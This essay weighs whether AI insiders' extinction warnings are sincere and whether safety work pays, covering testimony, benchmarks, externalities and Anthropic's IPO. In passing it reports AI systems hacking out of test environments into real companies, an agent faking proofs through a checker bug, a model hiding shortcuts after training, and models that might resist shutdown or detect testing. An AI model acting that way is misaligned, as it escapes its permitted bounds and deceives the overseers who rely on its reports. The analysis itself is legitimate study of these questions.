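Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded as the posts were spreading. In *Two dire warnings*, Marcus (2026) wrote that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but had given a disconcerting and plausible first-hand account of how people think at two leading AI companies. Talking Points Memo summarised this as too alarmist about timing "but not implausible", which blurs the point, because Marcus found the account of people's thinking plausible but did not say the same of extinction.

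The next day, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He argued that Coxon could testify to what his colleagues believed, but that knowing how to build a model does not make anyone an expert on how the wider world works, including wars. He also complained that nobody had explained convincingly how a superintelligent machine would get from wanting to take over to killing every human being. He thought the best attempt he knew, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a weak account of the killing.

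Defenders often answer that a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. That is a good answer to someone who already accepts that the machine would be far better than people at whatever decides the contest. But beginners know how strong grandmasters are from thousands of past games, and nobody has watched a superintelligent machine try to defeat humanity. Marcus's complaint therefore weakens a confident prediction of extinction more than it weakens an estimate of 10%, and it has almost no bearing on Coxon's claim that his colleagues were afraid.

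### Argument and testimony

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. "AI executives invented the danger, so there is no danger" would be a fallacy even if executives had invented it. People who admire the early warnings can make the same mistake in reverse if they treat Turing's brilliance as proof that machines will take control.

Critics of AI companies more often use a circumstantial ad hominem, which attacks a claim by pointing to the speaker's situation or conduct. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton described a parent who tells a child not to smoke because smoking damages the lungs, and a child who replies that the parent smokes. Walton thought the reply could be a reasonable challenge to the parent's sincerity, but that the child would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless. Kayser-Bril's complaint that executives signed the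 2023 pause letter and went on developing models has the same form. It is a fair reason to ask what those executives believe, but it isn't evidence that their models are safe.

A speaker's interest matters when listeners rely on testimony, that is, when they believe something because the speaker says so. It then makes sense to ask whether the speaker is honest, is in a position to know, and gains from being believed. An argument gives reasons that listeners can check for themselves, and those reasons are equally good or bad whoever gives them.

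Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that an unreleased model is dangerous, and a neutral tester then warns that it is. This tester would flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 such models, the tester would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 8 of the 80 safe ones. The legislator's estimate should therefore rise to 18 in 26, or 69%.

Now suppose the warning comes from a company that gains from alarm and would warn about 90% of dangerous models but also 60% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, it would warn about 18 dangerous ones and 48 safe ones, so a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 27%. If the company would warn about safe models just as often as dangerous ones, the legislator should ignore the warning and keep the estimate at 20%. A motive to raise alarm can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it can't by itself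 make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. Critics who expose a motive are therefore wrong to conclude from it that there is nothing to fear.

Wiener's argument would be just as strong if a company selling computers had made it, because anyone can check whether a learning program surprises its author or works too fast for people to follow. His reasons support the conclusion that machines can cause serious accidents before anyone stops them, but they do not by themselves show that a machine could kill everyone. That conclusion would also require something like Good's intelligence explosion, which is much harder to test.

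Marks also argued in a post, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”*, that AI systems frequently misbehave severely, and that systems from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without anyone asking them to. Marks works for Anthropic, but the hacked companies do not, and they can confirm or deny that it happened. Marks's interest still matters a little, because a speaker with something to gain may choose the most frightening incidents and leave out the tests in which nothing went wrong. A careful reader would ask how many such tests there were.

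Coxon's best-known claim, that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, is testimony, because outsiders did not hear the private conversations. The testimony is fairly good because he had worked alongside these people for three years and colleagues confirmed it under their own names. VandeHei and Allen (2026) also write in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly spooked in conversations with them over several months. But this is testimony about what people believe, so a listener can accept all of it and still doubt that the danger is real.

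Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is testimony too. He gave no calculation with it, so readers can only decide how far to trust his judgement. Talking Points Memo goes too far when it argues that such numbers have no basis and compares them to the pitches of young founders who promise investors absurd profits. Someone who studies alignment for a living may have a better sense of the risk than most people, even if he can't derive a number. But the difference between 5% and 15% probably means very little. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence deserves more trust than his percentage, because he is in a good position to know and the admission embarrasses his employer.

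VandeHei and Allen call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but think it reckless not to take them seriously, since insiders have seen models that the public has not. That access is a strong reason to listen when an insider describes what an unreleased model did, but a weaker reason to accept these warnings, because Coxon and Hubinger both said that the danger came from a system nobody had built yet. They know better than outsiders how fast AI is improving inside the companies, but their forecast also depends on what a superintelligent system would do, which nobody has seen.

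### How honest witnesses can mislead

If researchers all learned to fear AI in the same place, their warnings are not independent evidence of danger. Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later joined London's rationalists, a community that prizes careful reasoning and has long discussed the dangers of AI. Hindustan Times reports that he went to parties there with Logan Graham, who now leads Anthropic's testing of models for threats to national security. Three of the six members of Coxon's International Mathematical Olympiad team went on to work for AI companies. One of them, Joe Benton, left Anthropic's safety team in late August, shortly before Coxon resigned, and later wrote that humanity might not survive the race to build smarter machines.

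None of this makes their fear insincere, and beliefs people form by reading the same books as their friends can be well founded. But it does mean that the tenth worried post adds much less evidence than the first. Marks's remark about senior employees is open to a similar doubt. They may worry more because they know more, but former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic out of concern about safety and probably hired people who shared it, and those early recruits have had the most time to become senior.

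A broader and more useful sample comes from the survey of AI experts that Grace led in 2016. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most of the experts had no connection with the small group that Grace met in 2009, and they answered five years before Anthropic existed. They were guessing about machines that nobody had built, so the survey cannot show that 5% is right, but it does show that concern had spread well beyond a few friends in California before there was much money in it.

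An employee's sincere warning can also be useful to a less honest employer. TechCentral.ie points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for international coordination on AI soon after Altman took part in a meeting in North Carolina at which the US government urged other countries to regulate AI lightly. Altman may not have endorsed everything said there, and the column offers no evidence that Pachocki was insincere. But it notes that governments could coordinate by agreeing on minimal oversight, which is probably not what most people who heard his warning would expect. His sincerity therefore doesn't show what OpenAI wants from governments, and legislators would learn more from the company's comments on actual bills.

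## The case that safety is part of building capable AI

Safety work may not need warnings of catastrophe to justify it. Engineers test aircraft engines without persuading anyone that engines threaten civilisation, and some researchers think about AI in the same way. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the most popular AI textbook, called the problem of giving AI the right values an intrinsic part of AI research, as containment is of nuclear fusion research. Fusion fuel has to reach more than 100 million degrees, and in the most common type of experimental reactor, magnets hold it away from the walls. If the magnets fail, the fuel cools and the reaction stops, so nobody has to campaign for work on containment.

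Pushmeet Kohli, who led a team at DeepMind working on safe and robust AI, took a similar view in a 2019 podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said that a bridge is not a bridge unless it stays up, so bridge builders do not leave that job to separate specialists, and Kohli agreed. Wiblin and Harris joked in their introduction to the episode, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (2019), that nobody employs a few "bridge not falling down engineers". They added that, according to Russell, it may be time to retire the term "AI safety research" if this view is right. Google Cloud now uses the comparison with customers too, on a page about how businesses use its AI, which attributes a version with aeroplanes and bridges to Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind.

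Russell's comparison describes what AI research ought to be, and he evidently thinks that companies fall short of it. He did not mean that they could be left to work unsupervised. According to Bove (2026), he warned in February 2026 that big technology companies were recklessly gambling with the future of the human species.

### Three different claims

People who say that safety is part of capability may be making a conceptual claim, a causal claim or a commercial claim. Someone can accept one and reject the others, and each has different implications for who should pay for safety work.

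The conceptual claim is that a system that does not do what people want is not fully capable. Kohli explained why ordinary machine learning has this problem. Programmers used to tell a computer how to do a task, but now they mostly show it examples, which only partly describe what they want. The developer must then check whether the system has learned what they intended or merely memorised the examples. If a model deletes the tests it was meant to pass, it has learned the wrong behaviour and is not a finished product. On this view, the developer should pay for alignment, as a bridge builder pays for structural calculations.

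The conceptual claim that safety is part of capability depends a good deal on whose wishes count. A model that writes a convincing phishing email for a fraudster has done what its user wanted, so the claim covers misuse much less well than it covers failures to obey the user. The claim is also partly a matter of definition. On the usual definition of capability, a model can be very capable and badly aligned, and changing the definition would not make anyone do more work on alignment.

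The causal claim is that the same methods improve both safety and capability. Wiblin asked Kohli whether work on capabilities generally makes systems safer too, and Kohli said "Yeah, absolutely." If he is right, companies' ordinary research already makes their systems somewhat safer, and donors who pay for safety research are also paying for capability. Donors who don't want to subsidise AI companies would have to find safety research that doesn't improve capability.

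The commercial claim is that customers will pay for reliability. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it expects the market to reward safety. Kohli said that safety is not a tax on AI development, and asked Wiblin to imagine driving around the world. On a one-kilometre trip, a driver without a seat belt will almost certainly be fine. But suppose the chance of a serious crash is 1% for every 1,000 kilometres. The chance over the 40,000 kilometres around the Earth is then about 33%, so a driver with a belt is much more likely to finish. A company that plans to sell AI for decades has the same reason to invest in safety, and should be willing to pay for it without help from donors.

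However, seat belts are an awkward example. They became universal in new American cars only after governments required them, even though they protect the carmakers' own customers. Bridges do not fit the joke perfectly either. In Britain, a separate organisation has to check the design of the most complex road bridges, so some engineers do specialise in checking whether other people's bridges will fall down.

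A bigger problem with the fusion comparison is that fission reactors, which produce all of today's nuclear power, can run without full containment. A fusion reactor stops when containment fails, so its builders cannot ignore the failure. At Chernobyl, the builders could leave out a full containment building, which protects people nearby, because the fission reactors worked without one. The reactors generated electricity for years before one exploded in 1986.

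AI has problems of both kinds. Like a fusion reactor without magnets, a model that misunderstands instructions is not much use until its developer fixes it. A model that helps customers with chemistry homework and would also help a terrorist is more like Chernobyl. Some safety measures make a product worse. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) describes a 2015 lecture in which Russell discussed containment of AI itself as a research problem alongside value alignment. Containing an AI system means restricting what it can reach, for instance by keeping it off the internet. A coding agent without internet access is safer but less useful.

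### When better alignment made a better product

The best evidence for the causal claim comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned to continue text from the internet, so it might answer a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI changed this. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked models' answers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples and trained a second model to predict the rankings. OpenAI then trained the first model further to give answers that the second scored highly.

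The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that required sticking to a given text. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Alignment through human feedback was therefore a much cheaper way for a company to get answers people preferred than making the model 100 times larger.

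The small model was better than the big one at giving people what they had asked for, though it did not know more. Customers pay for that, so the experiment also supports the commercial claim. But human feedback made the models worse at some tests of reading and translation. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax", and recovered most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on the tests they used. When someone explicitly asked for toxic text, its answers were more toxic than GPT-3's, because the same training had made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

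A more recent argument is that poor alignment could eventually hold back capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, lists bottlenecks that might slow AI's progress from human level to superintelligence. One, which the paper calls the evaluation problem, is that developers improve a system by scoring what it does, but scoring gets harder once the system is better than any person at the task. If the scoring has a flaw, training will reward the system for exploiting it. Unless developers find evaluation methods that keep up and also ensure safety and alignment, performance may stop improving or even get worse.

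In an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became hard, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheats. Mathematicians would have no use for the fake proofs, so a company that wanted to sell AI for mathematics would have to prevent this kind of cheating even if it didn't care about safety.

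Genewein and colleagues do not know whether evaluation will be a serious barrier or a minor nuisance. Their argument gives companies a reason to catch only the cheating that interferes with training or sales. A system could get every proof right and still be dangerous in some other way. Genewein and colleagues also point out that human feedback is slow and expensive, which puts pressure on developers to save time and money by letting systems act with less supervision.

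### What safety benchmarks measure

If the causal claim were true in general, more capable models would do better on every test of safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether they did. The researchers, many of them from the Center for AI Safety, worked in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put each test on the same scale.
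2. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of these tests on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

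A correlation of 100% would mean that ranking the models by capability and by safety on that benchmark gave the same order, and −100% would mean that the order was exactly reversed. For comparison, two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
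|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting tricks that people wrote to get round safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
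| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly measured capability. This pattern supports the causal claim in areas such as avoiding misconceptions, where better models know more. But it contradicts the claim for sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, where more capable models did worse. In ethics, more capable models were better at recognising what is right but behaved worse in the adventure games.

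Because the correlations are high, the problems will probably shrink as models improve, which benefits anyone who uses them. But a donor who pays for that improvement adds little, because the company would have made most of it anyway. Ren and colleagues suggest that safety researchers work instead on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow.

Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for passing off capability gains as progress in safety, and give calibration as an example. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with accuracy. Across language models, it had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of 20.1%. A company that reported only the Brier score could train a larger model, watch the score improve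 and announce that the model was better calibrated. The researchers found a similar problem in results reported by Google DeepMind, which came from a part of a bias test that mostly measures capability and that the test's creators had included only for comparison.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The paper suggests that people often count work as safety research because a safety team did it. Companies also want to look responsible, and researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe their work as safety. This differs from the charge that safety researchers exaggerate the danger, since a researcher could describe the danger accurately and still be paid to work on something else.

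The Center for AI Safety has an interest in the results, because its researchers helped create some of the benchmarks that came out well, including WMDP. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, also led the work on ETHICS, which came out badly. The WMDP result was also almost inevitable, because a model that knows more in general will usually know more about viruses. A more serious limitation is that all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Companies have since trained their models specifically to resist jailbreaks and flatter users less, which could change the correlations, and Ren and colleagues recommend recalculating them whenever training methods change.

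### Failures that customers do not see

Benchmarks usually report a model's average performance, which is also what customers mostly care about. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research has to concentrate on the worst case. A score of 99.9% would be excellent in most of AI, but a safety researcher learns more from the 0.1% of cases in which the model failed. Navaie contrasts this with commercial aviation, where designers aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. He does not propose that number for AI, because nobody has the accident records needed to calculate it.

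Suppose model A fails once in every 1,000 tasks, and each failure costs someone a dollar. Model B makes the same kind of mistake only once in every 10,000 tasks, but once in every billion it does something that costs $1 billion. On a test of 10,000 questions, A will make about ten mistakes and B about one, and the test has only a 0.001% chance of revealing B's dangerous fault. Customers will prefer B because it makes fewer mistakes, but its average damage is slightly more than a dollar per task, about 1,000 times A's average of a tenth of a cent.

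Kohli was aware of this problem. He said that solving a benchmark is not the same as solving the task it represents, and his team was building "adversaries", programs that search for the input on which a model will do worst. For example, a slight change to a picture of a school bus could make a neural network call it an ostrich. His team also looked for mathematical proofs that a model would stay within certain limits on a whole range of inputs. His best reply to Navaie would be that good engineers look for rare failures too. That is true, but a company may stop paying them to do so once the product is reliable enough to sell.

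Wiblin asked Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training from human feedback, about Kohli's interview. In the transcript reproduced in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019), Christiano agreed that making AI do what people want is closely tied to making it more capable, and he was enthusiastic about Kohli's work with adversaries and proofs. But he thought that the failures most likely to do lasting damage to civilisation were different from those that would stop a product making money.

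Companies will work on making models understand what users want, because a model that cannot do this will not sell. Christiano worried more about a model that understands what people want but is not trying to help them get it. Such a model could please its customers for years if doing so served its purposes, and its developer might have no commercial reason to look for the problem. In 2019, Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would find a good solution, but he put the chance of losing most of the future's value at tens of percent.

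Training can make a problem less visible. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

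This is evidence against the idea that a developer can fix safety problems by training away whatever behaviour it dislikes. The episode was an accident in one training run, and Google uses it to explain why it does not normally penalise what models write in their reasoning. Google also has a commercial reason to prevent shortcuts, because they will eventually annoy customers. But it only knew that the hidden shortcuts had increased because it measured them separately. A company with less time or a smaller safety team could have seen the 61% fall, concluded that the training worked and released the model.

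### Harm that a company does not pay for

A company may know about a danger and still not find it worthwhile to prevent it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had not chosen to run them. Economists call such harm an externality. A company that pays for only part of the harm it causes will usually spend too little on preventing it.

Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage. If the accident happens, the company pays 5% of the damage, or $500 million, and other people bear the rest. The company can buy three kinds of prevention, starting with the cheapest.

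| Measure | Yearly cost | Chance of an accident | Expected damage avoided | Company's share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic testing | $3m | falls from 2% to 1% | $100m | $5m |
| Outside testers | $10m | falls from 1% to 0.5% | $50m | $2.5m |
| Constant monitoring | $30m | falls from 0.5% to 0.1% | $40m | $2m |

All three measures are worth buying for society as a whole, since each prevents more damage than it costs. But the company will buy only the basic testing, because it would lose $7.5 million a year on the outside testers and $28 million on the monitoring. The chance of an accident therefore stays at 1% when it should be 0.1%, and society loses $50 million a year that it could have saved.

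Suppose the company spends *c* on prevention, the chance of an accident is *p(c)*, and an accident would cause damage *H*. Society does best by minimising *c + p(c)H*, but the company counts only 5% of the expected damage, so it minimises *c* + 0.05*p(c)H*. Society should go on spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected damage, but the company will stop when another dollar prevents less than $20 of it.

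Customers can narrow the gap. If the accident would also cost the company $1 billion in lost sales, it would have $1.5 billion at stake instead of $500 million. The outside testers would then save it $7.5 million a year, which is still less than they cost. The company would hire them only if it bore at least 20% of the damage, and would pay for the monitoring only if it bore at least 75%. The commercial claim that the market rewards safety is therefore right, but the reward can be much too small.

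Five percent is only an illustration, and the real share will vary between accidents. A customer whose files a model deletes can complain, cancel the contract and perhaps sue, but the victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. No company can pay more than it is worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its share sale, so it could cover at most about a quarter of a $5 trillion catastrophe. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue. The commercial claim is therefore weakest for the risks that worry safety advocates most.

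Other AI companies also bear some of the harm from an accident. Genewein and colleagues think large accidents or near misses could turn the public and governments against further development. Restrictions would probably affect careful developers along with the careless one. This gives the industry a reason to want safety, but each company would prefer its rivals to pay for it. That conflict may be one reason companies that spend little on some kinds of prevention are still willing to support common rules.

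The company that creates the risk is usually the best one to pay for the missing prevention, and governments can make it pay through liability law, insurance requirements or safety rules. Funding from a donor is second best. In the example, a donor who paid for the basic testing would only save the company $3 million, since it would have bought those tests anyway. A donor who paid for the outside testers would add testing the company would not have bought, but would also be subsidising a company that could easily afford it.

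### Could safety work speed up the race?

Some people who worry about AI make the opposite complaint, that safety research may bring the danger closer by making AI easier to sell. For example, researchers concerned about safety did much of the early work on training models with human feedback, which OpenAI later used to turn its language models into ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success attracted billions of dollars to the industry and pushed Google and others to hurry.

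Nobody knows how much later this would have happened without them. InstructGPT's first stage, training a model to imitate good answers, made GPT-3 considerably more helpful, and somebody would probably have built a popular chatbot that way. Human feedback also gave researchers a practical way to train models to refuse dangerous requests. The net effect on safety is hard to judge, and any estimate should include how much the work sped up chatbots as well as the refusals it made possible.

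Christiano thought the average project to make an AI product work better was "roughly a wash" for the long term, because it helps solve the kinds of problem he worried about but also brings them closer. Suppose the field produces one useful safety result a year and a dangerous system is ten years away, so there will be ten results when it arrives. If a new project adds one result, but its product sells so well that the dangerous system arrives a year earlier, the total is still ten. If the system arrives two years earlier, the total falls to nine. A project that adds one result without changing the date raises the total to 11.

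The calculation is more favorable if progress in AI helps safety researchers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument, although it opposes racing. Researchers who study weak models often cannot tell whether their results will apply to stronger ones, and stronger models can also do some of the research. The tenth year of work may therefore be worth more than the first nine, and much of it may be impossible until stronger models exist. But this is also a reason to give researchers time with powerful models before anyone builds the next ones, and a race would take that time away.

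Safety research could also encourage a race by making it less frightening. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing see two rivals as facing a prisoner's dilemma. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each rival does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3. Only the order of the outcomes matters, not the exact numbers.

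Now suppose that racing is so dangerous that any company that races loses 2.5 points. A company that races alone gets 1.5 points, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. If both race, each ends up with -0.5 points, less than the 0 it would get by staying out. So neither races. Then safety researchers find a partial solution that reduces the penalty to 0.5 points. Each company now does better by racing, whatever the other does. Although racing is safer than before, both companies race and get 1.5 points each instead of 3.

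This can happen only if danger was holding the companies back. If they would have raced anyway, the same research raises each company's result from −0.5 to 1.5, which everyone should welcome. The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's six-week postponement suggests that danger restrains it a little, but the companies had released more products within weeks of their leaders' call to slow down. On balance, they look more like companies that would race anyway. The worry about safety research is therefore weaker today, but it would become stronger if governments or companies seriously considered stopping until the main problems were solved.

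The worry also applies much more to some kinds of safety research than to others. Companies will pay for most of the work that makes a model better at following instructions, because it gives customers a reason to buy the model. A test for knowledge of biological weapons, or a way to detect when a model takes shortcuts without mentioning them, adds much less to sales. Such work is therefore less likely to speed up the race, and companies have the least reason to fund it.

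## Do warnings pay those who give them?

In November 2025, when Anthropic was worth $183 billion, an interviewer asked its CEO, Dario Amodei, about the charge of hype. He answered that some of his claims "just can be verified now" and that others would depend on the future, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Outsiders cannot verify his motives directly, but they can compare what Anthropic and its rivals have said with what the companies have since spent, lost and gained.

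### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. "We take safety seriously" is cheap talk, because a careless company can say it as easily as a careful one. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. A driver who asks a passenger whether the road is clear can usually believe the answer, because a crash could hurt them both. But investors and legislators can't assume that an AI company shares their goals.

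A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not mean it. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used this idea to explain why employers might value a degree even if it taught nothing useful. If able students find studying easier, the degree may be worth the effort for them and not for others. Likewise, an act is evidence of sincerity only if it is less worthwhile for insincere people than for sincere ones, so a high cost alone is not enough.

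Suppose a company is deciding whether to delay a model for safety reasons. The delay would cost it *c* in lost sales and bring it benefits worth *g* through good publicity, friendlier legislators and easier recruitment. A sincere company also values the reduction in danger at *v*, while an insincere one puts no value on it. The sincere company will delay if *g + v* is greater than *c*, and the insincere one only if *g* alone is greater than *c*. So a delay reveals sincerity only when *c* lies between *g* and *g + v*.

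If *c* is $500 million and *g* and *v* are $300 million each, only the sincere company delays. If *g*, the value of the publicity, rises to $600 million, both companies delay, and outsiders can't tell which one is sincere. People who argue about whether a safety measure was sincere are often disagreeing about *g*, which is very hard to measure.

### What each view predicts

| | If the warnings are marketing | If the warnings are sincere |
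|---|---|---|
| Timing | They cluster around product launches and share sales | They follow new evidence of danger, even at awkward moments |
| Spending | Little money goes to safety work that customers don't notice | A substantial or growing share goes to such work, even when it slows products |
| Lobbying | Executives ask for strict rules in speeches and milder ones in private | Executives ask for the same rules in both places |
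| Behaviour under pressure | The company gives way once a principle becomes expensive | The company accepts a large loss, at least sometimes |

Some conduct is consistent with both sincerity and cynicism. For example, an executive who sincerely fears AI but thinks a more careless rival would otherwise win will keep releasing models, just as a cynic would.

The timing looks bad for Anthropic at first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a critic who uses Anthropic's products, lists the dates together. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 June 2026, and three days later its co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote an essay on AI that builds itself. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. Amodei's second essay, which announced the six-week delay, came out eleven days after the shares began trading.

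But Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that almost any warning would fall near one of these events. It released models on 22 September, around 7 October and on 9 November, published its share-sale filing on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Every day from 12 September to 29 November was within ten days of one of those dates. Critics would have found the same pattern even if Amodei had chosen the date of his first essay at random.

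There are also other explanations for why Amodei hardened his position in September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that Jacob Coxon's resignation had just made such worries mainstream, and that two American companies were far enough ahead to slow down without losing to China. The second essay is harder to explain as an advertisement for the share sale, because investors had already paid. But the founders and staff kept most of their shares, so they still had reason to care about the price.

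The critics have a stronger case on lobbying. Anthropic privately showed members of Congress a draft bill that would have overridden some state safety rules, but Amodei's November essay said that federal law should mainly be a floor and leave states free to go further. Tech Trenches trusts the private version more. Before the essay appeared, Anthropic had promised to rewrite that part of the bill, so the company may really have changed its position, but only after the draft leaked.

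### The share-sale filing

A company must describe the risks to investors before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic spent 93 of its filing's 335 pages (about 28%) on risks, while SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had spent 38 of more than 250 (at most 15%), according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An earlier draft of Anthropic's filing had about 80 pages on risks and 48 describing its business, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

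Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It warned that models might resist shutdown, hide information or behave in ways that resembled blackmail. It also admitted that models may recognise when they are being tested, which makes test results a poor guide to their safety. Wang and Soni write that few companies, if any, had ever warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

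Before Anthropic's IPO filing came out, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued that the company had risked unusually little by talking about extinction, and that a prospectus would change this by making it legally liable for what it wrote. This is only half right. Investors who lose money can sue a company for leaving out an important risk, but they will rarely get far by complaining that it described an unlikely one too fully, so a long list of risks protects the company. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists of risks are common. Anthropic would probably have included most of its warnings on its lawyers' advice even if it believed none of them.

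State of AI also predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger in terms of lawsuits, regulation and reputation, and Anthropic largely did. For instance, it warned that a serious accident at any AI company could bring "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company.

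That complaint is a problem for the simplest version of the marketing view. If talk of extinction impresses investors, Anthropic had good reason to include it in the filing, since it was about to ask them for more than $80 billion. Instead, Anthropic used milder language there than its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, had used on social media in September. Legal advice may explain the milder wording better than any theory about motives, but a company that believed fear would raise its share price would have had reason to overrule its lawyers.

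The filing is better evidence for facts than for beliefs. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently postponed training a new model by more than a month to protect the model from theft. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders never saw the original schedule, but accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, though it said it believed the market would reward safety. It called the work "resource-intensive" and did not disclose what it cost. A company with good evidence that safety was profitable would have had strong reason to show it to investors. This suggests that Anthropic's managers don't know whether their reputation for caution makes money, which makes it harder to believe that they designed the warnings as a reliable source of profit.

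### What Anthropic has gained

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The company sold about 956 million shares, and its seven founders sold more than 23 million, worth about $1.9 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Demand was so high that about half of the institutions that applied got no shares, according to The Irish Times's *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

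Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed 13% lower, at $97.17. News reports valued the company at about $2 trillion in the morning and $1.3 trillion in the evening, which makes the fall look much worse than it was, because only the higher figure includes shares that staff may receive later. The price later dropped as low as $73.85 before closing at $111.78 on 2 December, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). It reached a record $123.18 the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

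A company can warn of extinction and still complete the largest share sale on record, but that doesn't show that the warnings helped. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Investors would have paid much more for a company with thirteen times the sales even if its chief executive had never mentioned danger.

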